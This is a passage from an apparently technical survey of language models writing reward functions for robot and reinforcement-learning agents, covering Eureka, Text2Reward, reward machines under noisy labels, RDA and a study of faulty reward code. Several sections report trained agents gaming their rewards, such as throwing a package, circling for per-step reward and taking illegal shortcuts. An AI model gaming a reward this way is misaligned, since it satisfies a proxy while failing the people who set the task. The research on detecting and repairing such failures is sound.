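4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how its parts changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Five rounds make 80 reward functions, and Ma and colleagues repeated the whole process five times per task.

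The summary helps GPT-4 find parts of the reward that aren't working. In one round with a humanoid robot, the speed reward rose from about 1 to over 200 during training, while the posture reward stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for using energy, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. On nine of the benchmark tasks, giving GPT-4 only the fitness score instead of the summary lowered the average result by 28.6%.

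Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. Some of the better ones were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards, meaning they tended to be higher in situations where the experts' rewards were lower.

The humanoid's task was to run as fast as possible, and the fitness function measured only how far forward it moved. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing this score with comments from a person:

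- The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, so GPT-4 added rewards for alternating legs and an upright body and a penalty for having both feet off the ground.
- The next policy walked like a duck, with alternating legs and a very low body. GPT-4 increased the reward for being upright and added a penalty for a low body.
- The robot then hopped on one foot. GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally, but dropped the penalty for a low body, and the person had to ask for it back.

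A large majority of 20 people preferred the final gait to the one produced by Eureka's best automatic reward, although the final gait was slightly slower. The person meant something by "run" that forward speed didn't capture, and needed several failures to put it into words.

The code from this conversation also shows why names matter. The observation is a list of 108 numbers, and GPT-4 referred to them by position. For "both feet off the ground", it used entries 54 and 55. In the simulator's code, these are forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings start at entry 75. For "alternating leg movements", it used the difference between entries 12 and 13, which are the positions of the first two joints. The list doesn't name these joints, and in another simulator's humanoid, which Ma and colleagues also used, the first two joints are in the waist. Yet the comments beside the code describe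 exactly what the person asked for. The legs did start to alternate, perhaps because of the other changes, so someone watching the video wouldn't have noticed the mismatch.

### One sentence, line by line

Suppose a person tells a robot arm, "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker." The program below is a made-up example in the style of Text2Reward. Distances are in metres, and the simulator takes 20 steps per second.

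```
 1  def reward(env):
 2      reach = distance(env.gripper, env.cube)
 3      height = env.cube.z - 0.02               # 0.02 when on the table
 4      gap = distance(env.cube, env.marker_1)   # marker_1 is green
 5      gripped = env.is_grasping(env.cube)
 6
 7      r = 1 - tanh(5 * reach)
 8      if gripped:
 9          r += 0.5
10          r += min(height / 0.2, 1)
11          r += 2 * (1 - tanh(5 * gap))
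12
13      if gripped and gap < 0.025:
14          env.steps_held += 1
15      else:
16          env.steps_held = 0
17      if env.steps_held >= 20:
18          r += 5
19      return r
```

The expression 1 − tanh(5d) turns a distance d into a score. It equals 1 when the distance is zero, 0.54 at ten centimetres and almost nothing at half a metre, so the score rises as the robot gets closer.

| Words | Lines | What the sentence leaves open |
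|---|---|---|
| "Lift" | 3, 10 | How high, and whether height is worth anything in itself |
| "the cube" | 2–5 | Whether its position means its centre or its nearest side |
| "hold" | 5, 8–9, 13–18 | Whether to grip the cube, keep it in place or both, and for how long |
| "at" | 4, 11, 13 | How to measure the distance, and how close is close enough |
| "the green marker" | 4 | Nothing, if only one marker is green |
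| (no word) | 2, 7 | Whether to reward the hand for approaching the cube |

The right distance measure depends on the kind of marker. Line 4 uses the straight-line distance, which suits a marker floating in the simulated air. If the marker is a sticker on the table, the speaker presumably wants the cube above it, and the horizontal distance would be better. With the straight-line distance, line 11 would favor lowering the cube to the sticker while line 10 rewarded lifting it.

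The 2.5-centimetre tolerance in line 13 is also a guess, because one centimetre or five would be a reasonable reading of "at" too.

Holding takes time, but a reward function R(s) scores one moment at a time, so the program needs a counter, with one second as the threshold. A simpler approach is to check whether the robot is nearly motionless. For similar tasks, reward code in *Text2Reward* adds a bonus when the cube is in place and no joint is moving faster than a set speed, though a robot could pass that test for an instant and then drop the cube.

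The weights can change what the robot does even when every word is matched correctly. Suppose the marker is ten centimetres above the cube's starting position. With the cube at the marker, lines 10 and 11 give a reward of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Ten centimetres higher, they give 1 + 1.08 = 2.08, so the marker is better. If the weight in line 11 were 1 instead of 2, the reward would be 1.50 at the marker and 1.54 at the higher position. These lines would then favour lifting the cube past the marker, and only the bonus in line 18 would favour staying. The robot could discover that bonus only by happening to hold the cube at the marker for a second.

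Published code gives a clue to where such numbers come from. *Text2Reward* includes reward functions written by experts and by GPT-4 for two tasks, Lift Cube (raising a cube by 20 centimetres) and Pick Cube (moving a cube to a given position). GPT-4 had seen one example from a different task before it wrote its versions.

| Reward code | Bonus for success | Bonus for gripping |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube, expert | 2.25 | 0.25 |
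| Lift Cube, GPT-4 | 5 | 1 |
| Pick Cube, expert | 5 | 1 |
| Pick Cube, GPT-4 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

For each of the two tasks, GPT-4 used the numbers that the expert had used for the other. Xie and colleagues point out that GPT-4's Pick Cube reward did better than the expert's and suggest that language models can tune such values. It seems more likely that GPT-4 copied the numbers from the example it was given. Without an example, it chose round weights that added up to one, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The instruction did not specify the numbers in either case.

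### Who evaluates the result

These systems follow the same loop, though some skip a step. The language model writes a reward function, a program checks that the code runs, the robot trains or plans with it, a person or an automated system evaluates the robot's behaviour, and the model revises the code.

| System | What the model sees | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | An English form and a list of reward functions | A person's corrections |
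| Text2Reward | An outline of the simulator, sometimes with an example | Error messages and a person's comments on a video |
| Eureka | Source code for the observations | The benchmark's score and a training summary, or a person's comments |

The check mostly finds code that crashes. Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG2, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, tried to make it find mistakes in meaning too. Their prompt gives GPT-3.5 a description of the scene, the task, and an empty function with a note on each input. After fixing any crashes, GPT-3.5 writes a test of its own code, with situations in which the reward should be positive or negative.

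In one experiment, the model wrote code that chose target positions for objects in 32 tasks, such as arranging three cubes in a right-angled triangle, and 87.5% of its functions passed validation. It also wrote reward functions for nine tasks, though engineers supplied the parts they shared. This kind of validation can catch a wrong sign, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the same model writes the code and the test. If the model matches "the marker" to the red marker in the code, it will probably do the same in the test.

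Human evaluation can reveal preferences missing from the instruction, as with the robot that lay down the wrong way up. But it is slow, so systems that compare dozens of drafts generally use an automatic score.

Whoever writes that score also has to ground the instruction. In one of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function counts the task as done when the spout is within five centimetres of the bucket, even if no water leaves the kettle. In one experiment, Eureka revised the experts' reward and raised success on this task from 11% to 91%, but this measured only whether the spout reached the bucket. Yu and colleagues made similar choices when they evaluated "Lift the apple to 0.5 m". They counted an object as lifted if it stayed above 0.4 metres for one second, although neither the tolerance nor the time is in the instruction.

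Writing a reward function can help even when a score already exists, because many scores are too sparse to learn from. A robot that has never opened a drawer gets zero for every attempt, so the score doesn't show which attempts came closer. A good reward function gives credit for partial progress. Eureka's benchmark results are therefore strong evidence that language models can make a known goal easier to learn. They are much weaker evidence that the models can work out the goal from words, because the search discards any draft whose policy does badly on the score, regardless of how the model interpreted the words.

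### Wider searches

Later systems have mostly improved the search for reward code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes two from 2025. CARD uses feedback on the robot's trajectories to revise reward code without training a new policy in every round, which avoids much of the computation. PROF works offline, using existing data.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in Eureka, whose prompt keeps only the best reward from the latest round. If a round goes badly, the next one starts from a worse reward. The paper's system, R²E, keeps the five best rewards from the whole search. It also gives the language model three roles. The Explorer looks for unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious improvements to the best one, and the Evolver combines parts of two good ones. Each round still produces 16 drafts, but the Explorer writes a smaller share of them as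 the search goes on.

Chang and colleagues tested R²E on 14 tasks, using Qwen3-Max for every method that needed a language model. They scored six of the tasks on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the sparse score and 1 is the result of training on the human experts' reward. R²E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. Much of the difference comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward did so poorly that R²E scored about 8.1 and Eureka 3.1. R²E did better than Eureka on all six tasks, but without the cabinet task the gap is smaller, with averages of 1.36 and 1.13. Because rewards are selected using the benchmark's own measure, the improvement is also one in searching.

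Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, widen the search to include the robot's observations, which the earlier systems leave unchanged. Reward code can often use everything in the simulator, while the policy acts only on the observations it receives. If these leave out something the task needs, or present it in a form that is hard to learn from, the policy can fail even with a good reward.

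The LIMEN system has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a reward function and a function that computes the observations. It trains a policy on each pair, measures how often the policy succeeds, and uses the results to prompt for a new pair. The researchers compared LIMEN with searches that changed only one of the two functions.

| Task | Reward only | Reward and observations |
|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another on a grid | 19% | 99% |
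| Complete a series of steps across several rooms | 1% | 85% |
| Follow a moving target with a robot arm | 70% | 45% |

On the two grid tasks, the default observation was a small patch of the grid around the robot, which didn't directly describe where objects were relative to one another. The best rewards from the reward-only search included sensible bonuses for progress, but the policies couldn't use them. An observer might think such a robot had misunderstood "next to". On the arm task, the original observations were already sufficient, and the joint search did worse, probably because it produced needlessly complex observations. Changing only the observations failed completely on that task.

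The results for the multi-room task are less reliable than the table suggests. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the search five times, two runs found good solutions and three stayed below 10%.

They also tested how much the loop contributes by asking the model for 30 independent drafts per task with no feedback. On the task of putting one object next to another, the policies from these drafts succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the best design from the loop. Even the best single draft did far worse than the loop's best design on all four tasks compared.

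A draft can have a low success rate even if it hasn't matched a word to the wrong thing. In another task, a four-legged robot had to recover its balance and return to its starting point after a push. An early version of the reward function rewarded the robot for being near the starting point only when it was upright. A later version rewarded this all the time, so the robot could learn from attempts in which it was still unsteady. This change and better observations together raised the success rate from 32% to 55%. Both versions matched "return to the starting point" to the same distance, but differed in when they rewarded the robot for reducing it.

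## Deciding whether a described condition holds

Reward code in a simulator can look up the exact position of a cube, but a robot in a real kitchen has to work out where things are from cameras and other sensors, which are sometimes wrong. A designer can therefore match a word to the right feature and still get the wrong behaviour because the robot measures the feature badly. Suppose the instruction is "Put the mug in the sink", and the robot mistakes a mug on the edge of the sink for one inside it. The robot receives its reward and leaves the mug on the edge.

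### Labels and reward machines

In one common approach, a labelling function takes the state of the world and returns the named conditions that are true in it, such as "mug in sink" or "tap running". A reward machine then assigns reward based on which conditions have come true and in what order.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot on a 12-by-9 grid that has to visit the coffee machine and then the office. It earns 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. The robot's position can't determine the reward, because arriving at the office is worth 1 after a visit to the coffee machine and nothing before it. The reward machine supplies the missing memory. In outline, it works like this:

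| Current stage | Condition | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | At the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | At the office | Finished | 1 |

If the condition for leaving a stage is false, the machine stays in that stage. The labelling function L maps a state s to the set L(s) of conditions that are true in s, and a machine in stage u moves to stage δ(u, L(s)), where δ is the table of moves. The counter in the program for holding a cube at a marker was similar, since it recorded how long the robot had held the cube.

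A person can read the table and check that it expresses the task, but the rewards also depend on the labels. If the detector mistakes the printer for the coffee machine, the robot can visit the printer, go to the office and receive the full reward.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what happens when the robot's labels are unreliable. In their simplest task, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of the grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. For each cell, it has only an estimate of the probability that the cell contains gold. (This is doubt about what is in the ground, not about what the speaker meant by "gold".)

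The researchers compared three ways of using such estimates. The naive method treats a condition as true if its probability is at least 0.5. One of the pyrite cells had an estimate of 0.6, so the robot often dug there and went straight to the depot with worthless rock.

The second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for each stage of the reward machine and treats every detection as a separate event. Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it estimates has a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig, it believes with probability 0.3 that it has gold. After a second dig in the same cell, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

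| Digs in the same cell | Robot's belief that it has gold | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The formula gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. It would be right for digging in k different cells whose contents were unrelated. But a single cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the second dig succeeds only if the first one did. In the experiments, the robot dug in the same cell repeatedly, which raised its belief without improving its chances.

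The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the current stage from the whole history, so it can account for detections that are right or wrong together. A robot using it dug in several different cells.

Cameras can make the problem worse because they take many readings. Suppose a mug is sitting still on the counter, and 20 times a second a detector gives a 5% probability that it is in the sink. If the robot treats the readings as independent, the probability it calculates that the mug has been in the sink at some point reaches 64% after one second and 95% after three.

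Something similar happened in a simulated house where the robot had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done before it left. It couldn't see the kitchen from the foyer, and each chore had a small chance of being done already. With independent belief updating, the robot often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. The naive method failed in a driving task because it couldn't represent "possibly red". The robot often ran the red light by reversing into the junction with its forward-facing camera pointed away from the light.

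The robots in these experiments trained on correct rewards, and only their beliefs about their progress came from the unreliable labels. If the rewards had come from those beliefs too, a robot could have waited in the foyer, left the house and collected nearly the full reward while the kitchen was still dirty.

Temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as a robot with perfect labels in all four test environments. However, it needs a model trained specifically for the reward machine being used. In three of the environments, the researchers trained this model on 2,000 labelled episodes, and a new instruction could require a new model. They also tried GPT-4o as a ready-made labeller for the driving task. GPT-4o was nearly as effective as a model trained on correct labels, but its answers about single conditions can be used only with the naive and independent methods.

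### Learning the labels and the machine

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns a labelling function once and reuses it for many tasks. One test environment had a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes, with conditions such as a drawer being open or the red box being lifted. The researchers recorded themselves controlling the arm, labelled each moment with the conditions that were true, and trained a neural network to predict these labels. They then wrote reward machines for new tasks and trained the robot on rewards calculated from the network's predicted labels.

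The robot learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order, although no recording involved more than one box. When the task was to hold up the red box for as long as possible, it scored 1,538, compared with 736 for the best recording. It did less well, scoring 0.61 out of 1, when it had to find the green box, which could be in a closed drawer, and lift it.

The researchers also trained a network to predict the rewards for each whole task from the same recordings. This network had an advantage because it was given the test tasks beforehand. On the arm tasks, it led to policies that scored highly by its own predictions but earned almost nothing under the correct labels. Learning "lifted" and "red box" separately seems to need much less data than learning every task that combines them.

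Correct labels weren't enough for the arm to learn, because it almost never opened a drawer or lifted a box by chance. The method therefore also estimates how close the robot is to making each condition true or false. For "A and B" it takes the lower of the two estimates, and for "A or B" the higher. Two estimates per condition are enough to cover every task, but the combinations are approximate. A robot with a red circle on one side and a blue triangle on the other could get a high estimate for "red triangle" even if there isn't one nearby. The method adds these estimates to the reward in a way that guides learning without changing the best policy.

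A program that the researchers wrote for the simulator labeled the recordings, so the network learned from perfect examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions can still be ambiguous, and someone has to decide how high a box must be to count as lifted.

Someone normally has to write the reward machine, but Parac and colleagues' system, Prob-IRM, learns it from noisy detections and from whether each attempt reached the goal. People still choose the list of conditions. The system searches for a short set of rules that explains the attempts, with a penalty for each one left unexplained. The search gives priority to attempts with little uncertainty, so a doubtful detection is less likely to add a false step to the task. When a new attempt appears to contradict the current machine, the system learns another. Robots using Prob-IRM did about as well as robots with handwritten machines,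 and better than a neural network that had to remember the history without a reward machine.

### Scoring the whole instruction

A different approach is to give a model the whole instruction and a description or picture of the robot's behaviour, and use the model's score as the reward, so nobody has to list the conditions.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a neural network to do this in simulated houses. One kind of command was like "go to the cup" and the other was like "move the pan to the living room". The network received the command and four images, one facing each direction, and returned a reward. It learned from ten demonstrations per task by inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers compared it with a network that learned to copy the demonstrator's actions and one that learned from the true rewards. The table gives the percentage of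 tasks each completed.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward learned from true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The learned reward transferred to new houses better than the copied actions did, because the goal stays the same when the route changes. These results came from an exact planner that knew the layout. When the robot had to learn by trial and error, success in new houses fell to 14.9%, even with extra guidance.

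The images already marked each pixel's object type, so recognising a pan was not the difficulty. One common error was to reward the robot for reaching the destination without putting the object down, which suggests the network had learned only part of what "move the pan to the living room" means. Because the network had no separate component for "put down", an engineer couldn't have found the omission by reading the reward function. Some commands were also ambiguous, since a house could have two beds and the robot couldn't ask which one was meant.

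*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function. One of its tasks was a negotiation in which a user might want an agent to be "versatile", which is as hard to turn into a formula as "gracefully". After each negotiation, the system gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a description of the task, the user's objective (expressed through examples or a description), a text account of the outcome, and a question asking whether the outcome met the objective. The system converted "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to 0.

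In a simpler game, another player proposed how to split some money and the agent accepted or rejected the offer. The user had an unstated rule, such as rejecting anything below 30%. With ten examples, GPT-3 labelled new offers about as accurately as a small model trained on the same examples. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate while the small model, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 32% on average.

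A handwritten program turned each outcome of the game into text, and GPT-3 could base its answer only on what that program included. If the text gives the final deal but leaves out the offers along the way, GPT-3 has to judge "versatile" from the final deal alone. So although the engineers no longer choose a feature for the word, they still choose what evidence GPT-3 sees.

Image-language models reduce this dependence on a text account. CLIP, for example, measures how well a picture matches a caption, so a designer can describe the desired result and use the match score as the reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents learned most of the attempted tasks from short prompts, and that larger CLIP models gave significantly better rewards.

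Two sentences that a person would treat as the same request can produce different reward functions. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found that changing the template around the task name significantly affected how well the trained agents actually performed. The paper suggests that verbs such as "open" help less than a description of the finished state, because CLIP learned from captions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models, which give contradictory rewards for the same behaviour when the instruction is paraphrased.

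### Success without following the instruction

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward code with a model that examines the robot's behaviour. Their system, RDA, works in a loop:

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, each with a component for every subtask.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward function and records the results.
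3. GPT-5 receives images and reward values from the recordings. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason.
4. The system keeps the reward function with the best average score, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code.

In one task, the instruction was for a humanoid robot to go up to a package, get behind it, "maintain contact" and push it to a target. The benchmark counted any attempt that got the package to the target as a success. The robot trained with Eureka's rewards threw the package, which met the benchmark's definition of success but not the instruction to "maintain contact". Eureka revised its code using reward statistics, which didn't show how the package had travelled.

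RDA had a similar problem at first. Under an early policy, the robot always got the box to the goal, but it pushed by leaning its torso against the box. The policy's alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was only 0.30. GPT-5 had turned "maintain contact" into "place both hands on the rear face of the box", and it gave this subtask a score of 0.5. GPT-5 then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by a score for hand contact, so pushing with the torso received little reward. Alignment eventually rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

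The leaning robot is a less clear case than the thrown package. Lee and colleagues say it violated the instruction, but the wording they give for this example doesn't mention hands, and a robot leaning on a box is in contact with it. (A version they give elsewhere includes a requirement to use both hands.) GPT-5 may have been correcting the robot based on its own reading of "contact".

The revised code also measures contact poorly, because it scores each hand mainly by its distance from a single point at the centre of the box's rear face. A hand hovering 10 centimetres behind that point scores about 0.60, while a palm pressed against the box 20 centimetres to one side of the point scores about 0.36. GPT-5 receives these values when it evaluates the recordings, so a bad measurement could distort the evaluation as well as the training.

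Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's alignment averaged 0.70 and Eureka's 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. The difference was smaller on 12 tabletop tasks, where RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. In a separate test on two tasks, adding analysis of recordings to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, which suggests that most of RDA's improvement over Eureka comes from watching the behaviour.

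Another model, GPT-4.1, produced all the alignment scores by rating videos from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by five, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-designed reward on the package task. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

### Named conditions or a model's score

An engineer can test named conditions one at a time. If the robot leaves mugs on the edge of the sink, comparing the "mug in sink" label with photographs will show whether the detector is at fault. The label may come from a neural network, in which case the test can show which condition is wrong but not why. The list of named conditions also limits which instructions a robot can follow. For example, few robots will have a detector for "versatile".

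A model that gives one score for the whole instruction accepts any word, but a low score might reflect the robot's hands, the position of the box or something irrelevant in the picture. RDA narrows down the cause by asking for a score and a reason for each subtask. The reasons need checking too, because such models are unreliable at judging video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

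Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, suggest combining the two approaches by keeping a model's judgement of physical progress and adding explicit checks for requirements that the movement doesn't reveal. They found that general-purpose image-language models noticed dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones. A drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. For the mug, the model could score how the carrying is going, and a separate label, which an engineer can test, would determine whether the mug is in the sink.

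## Kinds of grounding error in written reward functions

Perfect sensors wouldn't help a robot whose reward function contains the wrong expression for a word. In the made-up examples below, the robot tries to maximize the expression. Every expression is valid code, so all of them would pass a test that only detects crashes.

| Error | Instruction | Faulty expression | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
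| Wrong object | "Put the lid on the pot" | `-distance(lid, pot_2)`, when the speaker means pot_1 | The robot covers the other pot |
| Wrong property | "Keep the tray level" | `-abs(tray.height - 1)` | The tray stays one metre up but can tilt |
| Wrong sign | "Stay away from the vase" | `-distance(gripper, vase)` | The gripper moves to the vase |
| Wrong unit | "Turn the dial 90 degrees" | `-abs(dial.angle - 90)`, with the angle in radians | The robot keeps turning the dial |
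| Wrong frame of reference | "Move the box to my left" | `box.y`, which increases towards the robot's left | If the speaker is facing the robot, the box goes to the speaker's right |
| Wrong threshold | "Shut the door" | `1 if door.angle < 0.3 else 0`, in radians | The door can stay 17 degrees open |
| Repeated payment | "Pick up the key and leave" | `0.01 * holding(key)` at every step, plus 1 for leaving | The robot picks up the key and stays |
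| Missing manner | "Put the glass down gently" | `1 if on(glass, table) else 0` | The robot may slam the glass down |
| No feature | "Don't wake the baby" | `-gripper.speed`, because the simulator doesn't record sound | The arm moves slowly but can still knock over a pan |

In the dial example, a small error has a large effect. A quarter turn is about 1.57 radians, but the reward keeps rising until the dial reaches 90 radians, which is more than 14 full turns.

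A wrong sign is easy to overlook in code. *OptArgus* (2026), which studies optimisation models written by language models, gives the example of a warehouse that should minimise the total cost of shipping, storage and shortages. If the code subtracts the shortage penalty instead of adding it, running out of stock makes a plan look cheaper. According to the paper, this error is often harder to spot than a missing term, because anyone looking for the shortage term will find it.

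Manner words often apply to only part of a task. A speed penalty would be a reasonable grounding for "gently" when a robot arm puts down a glass, but if it applied all the time, it would also slow the arm's return to its resting position. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use one reward for actions, which depends on the current subtask, and another for the choice and order of subtasks. They prove that this structure can express preferences that a single reward based on states and actions can't.

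Some concepts have no obvious feature. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write rewards for a racing game from an instruction that included "good sportsmanship". They evaluated the results by measuring how long each car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They added the second measure after some agents took illegal shortcuts. An agent that blocked rivals without touching them could still do well on both measures.

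### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

Xie and colleagues manually checked 100 *Text2Reward* reward functions from each of two kinds of prompt and found errors in about 10%. About 30% of the errors were in syntax or array shape, and most of the rest involved the wrong function or attribute, including attributes that didn't exist. The audit had no category for valid code that used a bad threshold or left out part of the instruction, so the share of functions that misrepresented the instruction could be higher.

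Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what happens when agents train on faulty code. They used 13 simulated environments: nine grid puzzles from the MiniGrid collection, two tasks in which an arm reaches for a target, and two in which a body runs or hops. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions for the main experiments.

One of the puzzles, DoorKey-8×8, requires an agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward only for reaching the goal, which an untrained agent almost never does by chance. Haiku had to add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping.

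Two kinds of failure recurred. Wang and colleagues call the first reward flooding, in which rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One draft reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so 50 steps forward earned at least as much. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

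The other was misunderstanding the environment's semantics or its interface, the set of variables and codes that a reward function can use. Some drafts used variables that the interface didn't document. Others mixed up the numbers that stand for actions. This is an easy mistake in MiniGrid, where 0 means "turn left" as an action, "right" as the direction the agent faces, "red" as a colour and "open" as the state of a door. A third failure, bonuses too small to guide learning, was rarer and harder to distinguish from ordinary training problems.

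To repair these failures, the system runs a trial of 500 training episodes and checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. Haiku receives its previous code, the figures, any warnings and a standing list of common mistakes, then writes a new version. After up to three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

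The table gives the average success rate over ten runs, in per cent.

| Task | No added reward | First draft | After refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The 58.3% for DoorKey-8×8 averages drafts that worked and drafts that failed badly, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five drafts, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of draft accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better with no added reward.

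In one DoorKey-8×8 run, Haiku's first draft gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The next version dropped the per-step reward and rewarded the agent for getting farther to the right than before. This works as a proxy for getting closer to finishing here because the goal is always on the right-hand side. The final version used progress to the right only to tell whether the agent was stuck, and penalised it for staying still too long. Success in the short trials rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%.

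### What the refinement loop contributed

The results above don't show that feedback caused the improvement, because the refinement prompt also contained the list of common mistakes, which the first-draft prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore varied what Haiku received when it revised its code.

| Information for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Training figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
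| Figures and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Figures, list and warnings about this draft | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list produced much of the gain. The specific warnings may have added more, but the difference between the last two rows was too uncertain to be sure. Choosing the best of three independent drafts also worked well, with 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. The tests showed no clear difference between this method and refinement.

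In a stricter comparison, the first draft and its revisions used the same detailed prompt, which explained every action, numerical code and available variable, and warned against repeated rewards. Each comparison started from the same draft and used ten paired runs.

| Model and task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
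| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for the greater chance of a false positive when making six comparisons. This is weak evidence against refinement, because five of the six differences favour it and ten runs can't reliably detect a gain of 15 points when individual runs vary by 40. But the result casts doubt on the large gains in the main experiment. Haiku's refined rewards for KeyCorridor scored 86.7% in that experiment but only 46.5% in this one, even though the prompt was better.

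One clear result of the detailed prompt was that none of the evaluated reward functions used an undocumented variable or an invalid action number. The automatic check behind this finding confirms that the names and numbers exist, but not that the code uses them with the right meaning, so a function that mistook action 0 for "move right" would pass.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, also tried to make the environment clearer to the model. Their system, CARD, adds comments and type labels to the variables in its prompt. In their tests, 12% of CARD's reward functions failed to run. Text2Reward's failed 48% of the time, often because the code used undefined variables. CARD's figure includes revised code as well as first drafts, and the systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the comments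 and labels helped.

Describing the goal in more detail seems to help less than describing the interface. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving. Rewards written from an extremely detailed description of the true reward often matched it no better than rewards written without any description. The model can look up what `action == 0` means in an interface description, but when given a description of the goal, it still has to turn many statements into features and weights that work together.

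Wang and colleagues' warnings could also cause harm. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of about 2,000. It warned of reward hacking in every round, and Haiku removed helpful parts of the reward in response. In a small test on KeyCorridor with three runs, switching off the same warning raised success from 71% to 100%.

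### Concepts that the person and the machine don't share

A machine can also learn the wrong reward by watching someone whose concepts differ from its own. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. More likely, they think they are standing on the pavement.

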